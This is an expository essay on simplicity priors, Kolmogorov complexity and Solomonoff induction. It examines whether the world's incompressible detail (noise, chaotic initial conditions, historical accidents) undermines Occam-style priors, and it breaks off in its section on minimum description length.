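# Simplicity priors and the incompressible detail of the world

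## Description length, incompressible data and the universal prior

A simplicity prior assigns higher initial probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability in advance (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of the observed outcome under that hypothesis, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Bayes' rule specifies how to update the priors but not how to choose them. Occam's razor, the old advice to choose the simplest theory that fits the observations, is one proposal for setting them. Since the 1960s it has had an exact form, in which simplicity is measured by the length of a computer program.

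The American researcher Ray Solomonoff, in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), gave each sequence of symbols a prior probability that depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. He warned in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1969 independently published the measure of complexity that Solomonoff had introduced, and Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970. The measure is named after Kolmogorov, although Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, call Solomonoff its first inventor. Solomonoff 

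arrived at it as a side product of his work on prediction. His main result, as Vitányi describes it in *A General System for Machine Learning*, was that a single distribution can replace any computable prior in Bayes' rule "with almost the same resulting predictions".

A small example shows where such a prior might run into trouble. Suppose the first page of a student's notebook lists how far a ball has fallen after each tenth of a second, and the remaining pages record a million tosses of a fair coin as 1s and 0s. One formula (distance equals half of g times the time squared) reproduces the first page to within measurement error, and a program for it might take a few hundred bits. The coin obeys the same mechanics as the ball, but the mechanics doesn't shorten the record of the tosses. To tell a reader which sequence came up, the student has to copy it out, which takes a million bits. Someone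 who favours short hypotheses seems to be betting that the world has a short description, yet coin tosses fill nearly all of this notebook. Whether the bet has gone wrong depends on what exactly the prior assigns probability to, and answering that requires some definitions.

### Programs as descriptions

Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, begin with a sender and a receiver who agree in advance on a description method, a rule under which each description picks out at most one object. Their only restriction is that a mechanical procedure must be able to carry out the rule. Descriptions can then be written as programs for a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. The usual mathematical model is a universal Turing machine, but LISP or Java would serve equally well.

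Fix one universal computer and call it U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and then halt:

K(x) = the smallest length of any program p for which U(p) = x

The first million binary digits of pi look like coin tosses, but their complexity is small, because a program of fixed size can compute them given only the number of digits to produce. In the code for whole numbers that Grünwald and Vitányi use, specifying the number n takes about log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits (all logarithms here are to base 2), or about 30 bits for a million. A string that looks irregular may therefore still be compressible. It is incompressible only if no method gives a description appreciably shorter than the string itself.

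Every string x can be printed by a program that contains x in full. For a million-bit string, that program needs a million bits for the string itself, a fixed number for the print instruction, and about forty bits to mark where the string ends. K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, can therefore exceed the length of x only slightly.

Conditional complexity, K(x given y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y as input. It measures how much remains to specify for someone who already has y. If y is x, almost nothing remains. If y is the law of fall together with the times on the student's first page, only the measurement errors in the distances remain. The conditional complexity of the coin tosses stays close to a million bits even if y is all of classical mechanics, because mechanics does not determine the sequence without the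 exact conditions of each throw.

Both quantities depend on the choice of U, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence. Switching from one universal computer to another changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x, because adding a fixed translator to the front of any program for the first machine turns it into a program for the second. The possible size of that constant is a separate problem, and so is the fact that no program computes K(x) for every x.

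### Why most strings have no short description

It takes only counting to show that nearly all strings are incompressible. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Ask how many of them have a program that is more than k bits shorter than the string, which means a program of at most n − k − 1 bits. There is one empty program, there are two programs of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, so the number of candidates is

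1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n − k − 1) = 2^(n − k) − 1

There are fewer than 2^(n − k) binary programs shorter than n − k bits, and each prints at most one string. The fraction of the 2^n n-bit strings that can be compressed by more than k bits is therefore less than 2^-k. For k = 20, that is less than one string in a million.

A fair coin makes all sequences of a given length equally probable, so the fraction is also a probability. The probability that the student's million tosses have a description shorter than 999,980 bits is below one in a million. The probability of saving more than one per cent, or 10,000 bits, is below 2^-10,000, a decimal that starts with about three thousand zeros.

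The argument does not depend on what the programs contain, so it holds for every universal computer and for any scheme in which each description stands for at most one object. A better compression method can change which strings have short descriptions, but neither it nor any future discovery in physics or computer science can increase the number of short descriptions. Because the argument ignores the programs' contents, it shows that almost every sequence a fair coin could produce is incompressible but does not identify any of them.

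### Code lengths as probabilities

Programs can serve as a basis for probabilities if, in addition, no program is the beginning of another. This condition lets the machine, which reads its input one bit at a time, detect the end of a program without needing a marker. Coding theorists call a set of descriptions with this property a prefix code. Grünwald and Vitányi give an example in which the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 stand for the numbers 1 to 4. The message 0111100 can then only be decoded as 1421, and a receiver can decode it from left to right without looking ahead.

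If a fair coin supplies the input, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^-L, a factor of one half for each bit. Because no program is the beginning of another, no run of tosses can start with two different programs. The programs are therefore mutually exclusive events, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. In the small example they add up to exactly 1, as a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth. This general limit is called the Kraft inequality. It requires the prefix condition. If every string of bits counted as a program, the two strings of length one would contribute 1 to the sum, the four strings of length two would contribute another 1, and the sum would grow without end.

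The correspondence also works in reverse. Given any list of probabilities, the Shannon–Fano code assigns an outcome of probability p a code word of fewer than log(1/p) + 1 bits. Choosing a code is therefore almost equivalent to choosing a probability distribution. Grünwald and Vitányi caution that the link is formal, since one may use the code for one distribution on data that come from another. Such a mismatch makes descriptions longer on average. When data come from a given distribution, no prefix code has a shorter average length than the ideal code, which uses log(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p.

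If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the ideal average is about 0.47 bits per toss, or about 469,000 bits for a million tosses. Knowing the bias saves more than half of the space, but no program can remove the rest on average. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that for any computable distribution f, the expected value of K(x) is at least the ideal average and exceeds it by at most K(f) plus a constant.

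Programs for U form a prefix code, so if each object gets the weight 2^-K, the weights sum to at most 1 and can serve as a prior that favors short descriptions. Each additional bit of description halves the prior probability. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable, but data can quickly make up the difference. Ten observations are enough if the longer hypothesis gave each one a probability near 1 and the shorter hypothesis gave each one a probability of one half.

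### The universal prior as a sum over programs

Solomonoff's universal prior applies this weighting to every program at once. Observations arrive as a growing sequence, so the theory uses a machine that reads its input from left to right, writes its output from left to right and never erases what it has written. The probability that the data start with x is then

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

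where each program counts only up to the last bit the machine reads before it completes x. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, a short introduction to the field, gives what he thinks may be the simplest reading of the formula: M(x) is the probability that the universal computer prints something beginning with x when random noise fills its input tape.

If the data were themselves random noise, every sequence of a million bits would have probability 2^-1,000,000, and past data would give no information about the next bit. The universal prior instead treats the data as the output of a universal computer running a random program. Short programs turn up by chance far more often than long ones, so sequences that a short program can print are more probable. If a program of fifty bits prints zeros forever, for example, a million zeros have probability at least 2^-50. *A Technical Introduction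 to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes this as assuming that the universe's description, rather than its history, is uniformly random.

Prediction uses the rule for conditional probability. After seeing x, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x). Programs whose output doesn't begin with x are ruled out, and this ratio is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

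Every output has infinitely many programs, but for finite strings and programs that halt, the long ones add very little to the output's total probability. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) equates the negative logarithm of that total, for a string x, with K(x), up to an additive constant. The shortest program alone therefore accounts for at least a fixed share of the total. An incompressible string has a probability of roughly 2 to the minus its length, which is about the probability of producing it with fair coin flips.

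A reasoner with this prior does not have to believe that some program produced the coin tosses and search for it forever. It can seem otherwise because every program in this sum prints a definite sequence, but the second form of the prior removes that impression.

### The universal prior as a mixture of chance hypotheses

A probability distribution over sequences is computable if some program can work out, to any accuracy, the probability it gives to each finite sequence. List all such distributions as μ1, μ2, μ3 and so on, and give each one a positive weight w(i), with the weights summing to no more than 1. The mixture is

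ξ(x) = w(1) μ1(x) + w(2) μ2(x) + w(3) μ3(x) + ...

and in the universal version w(i) is 2^-K(μi), so that distributions with short descriptions weigh more.

Members of this list can assign probabilities to many outcomes instead of predicting a single one. A fair coin, for example, gives every sequence of n tosses probability 2^-n. Other members are a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and the law of falling bodies with a stated spread of measurement error around each distance. A deterministic law is a special case that puts all its probability on one sequence. Each member's weight depends on the length of the rule that assigns the probabilities, not on the outcomes. The program that computes 2^-n is very short, and its length does not grow with the number of tosses.

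A simplicity prior of this kind gives high probability to short rules, and some short rules imply that the data will be incompressible. The student's notebook is what we would expect if two of the simplest rules on the list, the law of fall and the fair coin, both held for its data.

The two formulas amount to the same prior because Solomonoff's sum over programs is already a weighted mixture of distributions. A universal computer reads the description of some other machine T and then runs T on the rest of the input, so we can group the programs in the sum by the machine they describe. The programs that describe T contribute 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of T's description, multiplied by the probability that T prints something beginning with x when its input is coin tosses. That probability defines a distribution over sequences, so adding the contributions from all machines gives a weighted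 mixture of distributions.

This also explains how the first form handles coin tosses. One very simple machine copies its input to its output, so when it is fed random bits, it produces a fair coin. The programs that invoke this machine consist of a short instruction followed by an arbitrary string, and they are the same "print the following" programs that every incompressible string has. Although each one seems only to memorise the data, together they are the fair-coin hypothesis. After a million tosses, the programs that match the data so far are split equally between those that print a 1 next and those that print a 0, so each outcome has a probability of one half.

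Hutter states that the mixture with weights 2^-K coincides with M up to a constant factor. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) gives an exact version, in which every sum-over-programs prior equals a mixture with suitable weights and every universal mixture equals the sum over programs for some universal computer. The sorting argument gives weights slightly different from 2^-K, because they add together all the ways of writing a hypothesis down, while K counts only the shortest. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* treats this as an advantage, since a hypothesis can then be probable because random code produces it in many ways. It also acknowledges a drawback, that these weights lack the invariance of those based on K.

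A second complication is that no algorithm can list all the computable distributions and nothing else, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish (the halting problem). Levin therefore enlarged the class to the lower semicomputable semimeasures. An algorithm can approximate each of these functions from below, and the probabilities of a sequence's possible continuations can add up to less than the probability of the sequence itself. The missing probability belongs to programs that print the sequence and then never print another bit.

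Opinions differ on what the gap means. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares it to the chance that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity and points out that if the world might end, one could encode the ending in the data. His view seems safer, because the gap entered the theory to get around a problem with listing functions. Rescaling the probabilities can make them add up properly, but *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* notes that the result can no longer be approximated from below. None of this matters much for the notebook.

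### Dominance and the bound on log loss

The mixture form has one property from which most of the theory follows. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the whole is at least as large as any one of its parts:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μi(x), for every hypothesis i and every sequence x

This is dominance. The mixture never gives data less than a fixed fraction of the probability that any hypothesis in it gives, and the fraction is the weight of that hypothesis. Dominance is a slightly wider notion than being a mixture, since Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, construct a function that dominates everything in Levin's class and yet is not a universal mixture. (They prove that a universal mixture must leave a gap after every sequence, including the empty one. Their function leaves none there: its probabilities for a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 add up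 exactly to its probability for the empty sequence.)

To see what dominance is worth to a forecaster, one needs a way of scoring forecasts. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits. A predictor that gave the actual outcome a probability of one half loses 1 bit, one that gave it a quarter loses 2, and one that was certain and right loses nothing. Successive conditional probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the successive losses add up to minus the logarithm of that probability. Taking logarithms on both sides of the dominance inequality and changing the signs gives

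−log2 ξ(x) ≤ −log2 μi(x) − log2 w(i)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of hypothesis i. The mixture therefore loses at most −log2 w(i) bits more than hypothesis i. Sterkenburg stresses that this bound is a constant and that it holds on every sequence of outcomes. It requires no assumption about the source of the data, which could be a coin, a machine, or an opponent trying to make the forecaster predict badly. The bound holds simultaneously for all the hypotheses in the list, including whichever turns out to have done best.

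A hypothesis with weight 2^-100 has a probability of less than one in 10^30 before any data arrive, yet the mixture's total loss can never exceed that hypothesis's loss by more than 100 bits. If the hypothesis is the fair coin, it loses exactly 1,000,000 bits on the student's tosses, and the mixture loses at most 1,000,100. The excess is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per toss. Over a billion tosses, the total excess would still be at most 100 bits.

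If the hypothesis with weight 2^-100 is instead a deterministic law that gets every bit right, its own loss is zero and the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. Each outcome to which the mixture gave a probability below one half adds more than 1 bit to the loss, so there can be fewer than 100 such outcomes. Hutter obtains a similar figure from a voting argument. Deterministic hypotheses vote on the next bit, each with its own weight, and those that were wrong are discarded. A mistaken vote eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below the true law's weight of 2^-100, so at most 100 mistakes are possible. By comparison, a learner who works through a numbered list and always trusts the first hypothesis not yet refuted can make m − 1 mistakes before reaching number m, and a law that takes 100 bits to write down may be very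 far down the list.

Solomonoff proved a companion result for laws of chance in 1978. Suppose the tosses really do come from the hypothesis with weight 2^-100. The squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, added up over heads and tails and over all tosses, have an expected total of at most 100 times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 69. If the coin is fair, a forecast of 0.6 for heads adds 0.02 to this total. On average, the mixture can therefore be that far off at most about 3,500 times, even if the tossing never stops, so its forecasts settle at one half.

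A constant bound on the extra loss starts to matter only when the observations far outnumber the bits in the description of the hypothesis. Over 100 tosses, an allowance of 100 extra bits guarantees nothing useful, because someone with no theory who always answers "one half" loses exactly 100 bits. Moreover, the derivation assumes only that the weights are positive and sum to no more than 1, which leaves open how far dominance supports a preference for simplicity in particular.

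The bound also applies to a hypothesis that memorises. The list includes the deterministic distribution that gives probability 1 to exactly the student's million tosses. Its loss on them is zero, but its description has to contain the tosses, so its weight is about 2^-1,000,000 and it limits the mixture's loss to about a million bits. The fair coin sets nearly the same limit because its description is short but it loses one bit per toss. To cover toss 1,000,001, the memorised sequence needs another bit of description, while the fair coin needs none.

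## Which parts of the world resist compression

The student deliberately used an artificial source of detail, a coin. Critics of the preference for short descriptions suspect that most of the world is more like the coin tosses than the falling ball. They usually target an account of scientific laws that predates the computer.

### Laws as compressed data

The Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach held that laws of nature save labour. A physicist who studies how light bends as it passes from air into glass can remember the rule sin α / sin β = n and the value of n for the glass, instead of recording every pair of angles. Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity*, trace this idea through later writers. Solomonoff called laws "summaries of large amounts of empirical data about the universe" and added that each one yields a compact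 code for the data behind it. The physicist Paul Davies used the planets as an example, since Newton's laws connect their positions at all times to their positions and velocities at one time. The cosmologist John Barrow held that the world is intelligible because it is algorithmically compressible, and that a world that wasn't would have no simple laws.

Wheeler (2019) argues in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* that a law of nature is any algorithm that belongs to the best possible compression of all the data in nature. If those data were incompressible, there would be no laws. A simplicity prior does not require a theory of what laws are, but it would be useless in such a world, because no short hypothesis would predict better than guessing.

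### Perturbations in every measurement

The philosopher James McAllister argued in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003) that sets of empirical data are incompressible because perturbations, causal factors "that cannot be reduced to any pattern", help to determine each data point. Friction, dirt, vibration, impure samples and the observer's own reactions all affect a reading. McAllister meant raw readings. As Wheeler explains, he thought that data seem compressible only because people picture figures already cleaned. In his view, laws pick out patterns that the data exhibit with a certain amount of noise, which he distinguished from compressing the data.

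One of McAllister's examples is the formula that Johann Balmer found in 1884 for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Balmer was trying to fit measurements and had little theory to defend, and his formula agreed with the data to within one part in 40,000. McAllister called this agreement impressive but denied that the formula compressed the data, because it does not reproduce the measured figures exactly.

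That seems too strict. Suppose a spectral line could lie anywhere in the visible range, which is about 300 nanometres wide. A formula accurate to one part in 40,000 narrows this to a window of roughly 0.025 nanometres, which saves between 13 and 14 bits per line. The record must still include any further digits. For a handful of lines, the total saving might be less than the number of bits needed to state the formula and its constant, but it grows with each additional line.

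McAllister also appealed to statistical tests of randomness, with mixed results. Raw measurements fail the simplest one, which requires all digits to turn up equally often. The first digit of a physical measurement is a 1 about 30 per cent of the time and a 9 less than 5 per cent of the time, a regularity known as Benford's law. A code that exploits these frequencies needs an average of about 2.9 bits for a first digit instead of 3.2. McAllister attributed the regularity to the choice of units, but Wheeler points out that correcting for the units would be the kind of processing McAllister had ruled out.

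Twardy, Gardner and Dowe replied in 2005 that scientists compress empirical data all the time. Their evidence came from minimum message length, a statistical method that Chris Wallace developed from the 1960s on. For example, a statistician can fit a curve and record how far each data point lies from it. If the curve fits well, the distances are small numbers, which take fewer bits than the original readings. Wheeler quotes their list of applications, which includes psychiatry, protein structure, wildfires and the behaviour of lost people. They counted "dozens if not hundreds of papers" and treated each as a counterexample. A few clear cases are enough to refute McAllister's claim, because it was about empirical data in general. But we can't infer from the list how much of the world's data would compress, since people tend to publish the patterns they find.

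According to Wheeler, McAllister (2005) replied in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* that the method has to store as many numbers as the original data set contains. If the universe holds infinitely many data, the list of distances is also infinite, and the message is no shorter. He also called the method "enumerative compression", which he took to be fundamentally different from algorithmic compression.

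Wheeler responds that nobody has established that the universe is infinite. A more direct reply is that infinite lists can differ in how many bits they need per entry. If a coin usually lands heads, compression keeps saving bits per toss however long the tossing continues. The distinction between kinds of compression doesn't help McAllister either, because K(x) counts a program's bits the same way whether it contains a formula, a long list of corrections or both.

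McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, now accepts that a formula plus a record of the discrepancies is typically shorter than a bit-by-bit transcription if the pattern accounts for much of the variance. His example of sea levels shows how large the effect can be. Because the earth rotates, mean sea level is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. Uneven gravity adds smaller variations, which by themselves would make the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than the sea around Sri Lanka.

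Heights that range over twenty kilometres take about 21 bits each to record to the nearest centimetre. If the location of each reading is known, a short formula for the earth's ellipsoid accounts for most of that range. If the remainder spans 200 metres, it takes a little over 14 bits per reading, so the formula shortens the record by nearly a third.

McAllister now disputes what compression proves. He argues that we have no special reason to think the pattern that compresses a data set best matches a real structure in the world, since a change in the noise can change which pattern does best. One can accept this argument and still conclude that the data can be compressed.

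### Incompressible starting conditions

Chibbaro and Vulpiani agree with McAllister that typical empirical data are incompressible, but they trace the problem to initial conditions, the exact state in which a system starts. Their main example is the Bernoulli shift, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) mod 1

Here "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part, so 0.3 leads to 0.6, then to 0.2 (from 1.2), then to 0.4. In binary, doubling a number moves the point one place to the right, and "mod 1" deletes the digit now to the left of the point. A start of 0.11010000... becomes 0.1010000..., then 0.010000.... The rule only reveals, one by one, digits that the starting value already contained.

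The complexity of the sequence therefore depends on the starting point. If the system starts at one third, which is 0.010101... in binary, it alternates between one third and two thirds forever. Such starting points are rare, because almost all infinite binary sequences are complex. Per Martin-Löf proved this, extending what a counting argument shows for finite sequences. A typical starting point produces an irregular sequence, even though the rule fits on one line.

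Suppose someone wants to send a friend 1,000 steps of the system, each accurate to 2^-10, or about a thousandth. The rule and the starting value are enough, but the starting value is long. Any error in it doubles at every step, so after 1,000 steps it has grown by a factor of 2^1,000. To keep the last value accurate to 2^-10, the sender has to give the starting value to an accuracy of 2^-1,010, which takes about 1,010 bits. Each additional step requires another bit. With a pendulum, the effect of an error in the period grows only in proportion to the number of swings, so forecasting 1,000 swings takes about ten bits more than forecasting one.

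How much the one-line law saves depends on what the friend wants to know. If the friend only needs to know whether the value is in the lower or upper half of the range at each step, the record takes 1,000 bits. The law needs a starting value of the same length, so it saves nothing. If the friend wants ten binary digits for every step, a table would take 10,000 bits, and the law replaces it with little more than 1,010. This saving is possible because neighbouring entries in the table share nine of their ten digits. The law removes that repetition but can't remove the one new bit that appears at each step.

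Davies wrote that chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially, are not algorithmically compressible. Chibbaro and Vulpiani reply that he confused the law with its output. The law of a chaotic system can be trivially short, but its output inherits the complexity of the initial conditions. Three bodies attracting one another by gravity usually move chaotically, so even Newton's laws do not compress every astronomical record.

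Turbulent fluids are a more extreme case. The Navier–Stokes equations that govern them fit on one line, but by Chibbaro and Vulpiani's rough formula a strongly turbulent flow has between about 10^13 and 10^20 degrees of freedom. Nobody can measure a starting state of that size. Physicists still accept the equations because they give correct short-term forecasts, long-run averages and statistical features of the flow. So a short law can be informative about data without compressing the exact sequence to anything near the law's own length. Chibbaro and Vulpiani argue well against equating laws with compressed data, but their examples give no reason to expect the laws themselves to be long.

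Wheeler also uses chaos to answer McAllister's point about perturbations. The dirt and vibration that disturb an experiment have their own causes, which may obey the same simple laws. He illustrates this with Rule 30, a program studied by Stephen Wolfram in which a row of black and white cells changes colour step by step. Each cell takes its left-hand neighbour's previous colour if the cell and its right-hand neighbour were both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. From a single black cell, the rule generates a large pattern with many irregular regions. An observer confined to one region might be unable to compress what they saw, although the whole pattern has a very short description. We do not know whether our universe is like this, since it would need a simple starting state as well as simple laws.

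### Accidents of history

One can also make the objection without physics. A genome depends on which mutations happened to survive, a coastline on where rock happened to give way, and a chronicle on who happened to win. No formula seems to generate such things. Chibbaro and Vulpiani imagine a friend on Mars who wants tables of logarithms. The sender only needs to transmit a few rules for calculating them, however many entries the friend needs. If the friend wants football results or lottery draws instead, the sender has to transmit every one, so the message grows in proportion to the number of events.

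Lottery results clearly resist compression, but football results, coastlines and genomes can be partly compressed. Strong football teams beat weak ones more often than not, so a code that uses past results would save some bits. Each surveyed point on a coast lies close to the one before it, so full coordinates are unnecessary. A genome has an alphabet of four letters and so takes at most two bits per letter, but a second human genome takes far fewer once the first is available, because the two agree at most positions. In the notation of conditional complexity, K(second genome | first genome) is much smaller than K(second genome). An accident may take many bits to record the first time, but its later copies and consequences often take far fewer.

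Quantum mechanics may keep adding incompressible detail to the world, beyond what was there at the start. On the Copenhagen interpretation, nothing in the earlier state of the world determines the result of a measurement, so each result would add more. Some physicists, including Gerard 't Hooft, are looking for a deterministic theory that underlies quantum mechanics. Wheeler concedes that if the Copenhagen interpretation is correct, his theory will have to settle for probabilistic laws. These need not be complicated. *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws* (Barrett and Chen, 2025) formulates one kind of probabilistic law as a constraint on the relative frequencies and the randomness of events in every physically possible world. Such a law requires the sequence of results to be patternless.

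### How far a billion bytes of Wikipedia compress

An encyclopedia is full of names, dates and other particulars, and programmers have competed for years to compress one. The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter sponsors, uses the first billion bytes of Wikipedia. An ordinary zip program reduces them to about 300 million bytes. The record listed on the prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, is 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024. The total includes the program that unpacks the file, so contestants can't gain by hiding text in the program.

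The Large Text Compression Benchmark, a separate ranking for the same file, has a smaller total. Tom's Hardware, in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (2026), reports it as 89.35 million bytes, achieved by a program called cmix-neif 2.0. This is less than an eleventh of the original size, or about 0.71 bits for each 8-bit byte.

Another entry shows the connection between compression and forecasting. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) reports a total of 105,388,353 bytes for a compressor whose only predictor is a neural network. The network assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and the more probable it made the actual piece, the fewer bits that piece needs. The network then learns from the piece before moving on. The unpacking program repeats the same learning, so the compressed file only has to contain a small starting network instead of the fully trained one.

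Wikipedia is a favourable case because people wrote it in a shared language for others to read, so it is weak evidence about raw instrument readings. It does show that a record full of historical accidents can be highly compressible. The smallest version still totals about 715 million bits (89.35 million bytes), and some of these bits presumably encode facts that no reader could have guessed. It is hard to tell how many, because each total is only an upper limit on the file's complexity, and a better program could lower it. The smallest version is already 23 per cent below the prize's 2019 baseline of 116,673,681 bytes for the same text.

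### Why a proof of incompressibility is almost never available

Producing a short program that prints a string proves that the string is compressible. Proving that it is incompressible would require ruling out every program shorter than the string, and running them all doesn't work because of the halting problem.

Chaitin showed that cleverer mathematics does not remove the difficulty. For any system of axioms in which a computer can check proofs, we can write a program that goes through all possible proofs one by one until it finds a proof that some string has a complexity above 20,000 bits, then prints that string and stops. Suppose the system proves only true statements, and the whole program, including the axioms and the number 20,000, is 10,000 bits long.

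If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,000 bits would have printed a string that has no program of 20,000 bits or fewer. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. The system therefore cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above 20,000 bits, even though nearly all million-bit strings far exceed that. Stronger axioms can raise the limit, but only by roughly the number of bits it takes to state them. The system can still prove that some short strings are incompressible, because there are few enough shorter programs to rule out one by one.

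Statistical tests cannot prove that a sequence is incompressible. Wheeler mentions that even the digits of pi pass for a random walk. When a short law does exist, it can be practically impossible to find from data alone. Chibbaro and Vulpiani estimate that reconstructing a deterministic law from observations, to only fair accuracy, takes about 10^12 observations if the system's behaviour has six dimensions and 10^16 if it has eight.

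McAllister therefore could not have established his thesis by examining data sets. He needed an argument about how data arise, and his appeal to perturbations was one. The lack of proofs does little to help his opponents, however, because the counting argument still applies. Someone who hopes that an undiscovered program will shorten the student's million tosses has to doubt that the coin was fair.

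### Partly and fully compressible records

A record is fully compressible if a program of roughly fixed size can generate all of it, however long it grows, as with the digits of pi. A record is partly compressible if it has a description appreciably shorter than the record itself, but that description must lengthen as the record grows, as with the sea heights. McAllister once argued that if data were compressible, scientists would gain no information by collecting more of them. This holds, at most, for fully compressible data. In a partly compressible record, each new reading adds some bits that can't be computed from the law.

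Perturbations, chaotic dynamics and historical accidents make it very unlikely that our observations are fully compressible. But a simplicity prior is useful as long as they are partly compressible, and the measurements of spectral lines, sea levels and encyclopedia text are all evidence of partial compressibility.

A simplicity prior can strongly favour a law that shortens the record by only a small fraction. Suppose the first page of the student's notebook lists 40 distances at 20 bits each, for a total of 800 bits. If a program for the law of fall takes 300 bits and the measurement errors take 8 bits each, the page shrinks to 620 bits. The saving of 180 bits is less than 0.02 per cent of a notebook that also contains a million coin tosses. But each bit saved doubles the law's relative probability, so the law of fall is roughly 10^54 times as probable as the hypothesis that the distances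 are as patternless as the tosses.

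## Separating regularities from unpredictable detail

The law of fall came out 180 bits ahead of the patternless hypothesis in a calculation that left out the million coin tosses in the rest of the notebook. Including the tosses would not have changed the result. If both hypotheses treat them as tosses of a fair coin, each gives them a probability of 2^-1,000,000, and this factor cancels when we divide one hypothesis's probability by the other's.

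This cancellation is the main reply to the objection from incompressible detail. Stating it generally requires the idea of a two-part description, which consists of a statement of a hypothesis H followed by the data D, encoded with the hypothesis's help. Its length is

L(H) + log(1/P(D given H))

where L(H) is the length of the statement. If the prior gives H a weight of 2^-L(H), Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of H proportional to 2 to the minus this total. The relative probability of two hypotheses therefore depends only on the difference between their totals. A thousand bits of detail that cost every hypothesis a thousand bits lengthen all the totals equally and leave the differences as they were.

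The reply also applies to starting conditions. Two physicists might accept the Navier–Stokes equations but disagree about a fluid's viscosity. To reproduce a strongly turbulent flow exactly, each would have to specify a starting state with at least 10^13 numbers. If both need the same number of digits, the starting state adds the same length to both descriptions, and neither physicist has to write it down. They can settle the disagreement by checking which viscosity gives better short-term forecasts and averages.

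Detail cancels out of a comparison between hypotheses only if they all encode it in the same number of bits. A hypothesis that predicted the tosses from the movements of the student's thumb would encode them in fewer bits and gain an advantage equal to the number of bits saved. The tosses would then rightly count as evidence.

### A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time

Suppose the student replaces the fair coin with a bent one, and 700,000 of the million tosses land heads. The fair-coin hypothesis still loses 1 bit per toss, or 1,000,000 bits in all. A hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 0.7 loses log(1/0.7), or about 0.515 bits, on each head and log(1/0.3), or about 1.737 bits, on each tail. Its total is

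700,000 × log(1/0.7) + 300,000 × log(1/0.3) ≈ 881,300 bits

The biased-coin hypothesis therefore wins by about 118,700 bits, less the few bits it takes to state the bias. In terms of probability, it is ahead by a factor with more than 35,000 digits. (A coin with this bias won't usually land heads exactly 700,000 times, but the typical deviation changes the margin by only about 560 bits.)

The remaining 881,300 bits are almost certainly incompressible. Any rival distribution chosen in advance may give some records at least 2^k times their true probability. The rival's probabilities for these records add up to at most 1, so their true probabilities add up to at most 2^-k. The chance that the rival encodes the actual record in at least 20 fewer bits than the true distribution does is therefore below one in a million. This holds even if the rival is the universal prior.

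Noise makes up 88 per cent of the record, yet the evidence for the coin's bias is overwhelming. A description that assumes a fair coin has to include this incompressible remainder too. A large remainder here is therefore not a failure of simple hypotheses, contrary to the objection from incompressible detail.

A bias of 0.7 takes only one decimal digit to state. In general, the student has to decide how many digits to include, since each one lengthens the hypothesis but may shorten the encoding of the tosses. Rounding 0.7 to 0.6 would waste about 31,000 bits on this record, while an error of 0.001 would waste fewer than four. For a million tosses, the best compromise is to choose among values about 0.0016 apart. There are about 630 of them, so naming one takes just over 9 bits, and the rounding wastes less than 1 bit on average. At a saving of 0.119 bits per toss, it takes about 85 tosses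 to make up for ten extra bits.

The same accounting limits how elaborate a hypothesis can become. Suppose the student gives odd-numbered and even-numbered tosses separate biases. The second bias adds eight or nine bits to the hypothesis. If the coin behaves the same way on all tosses, fitting the second bias shortens the encoding of the record by less than 1 bit on average, so the total gets longer.

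### Minimum description length and minimum message length

Two statistical methods turn this accounting into a procedure for choosing hypotheses. Chris Wallace and David Boulton published minimum message length in 1968, and Jorma Rissanen published minimum description length ten years later, according to Dowe's *MML, MDL, Minimum Encoding Length Inference*. In their basic form, both select the hypothesis with the shortest two-part description. The statistician measures length with a code suited to the problem, such as one for curves or family trees, rather than by finding the shortest program on a universal computer. This makes the lengths computable.

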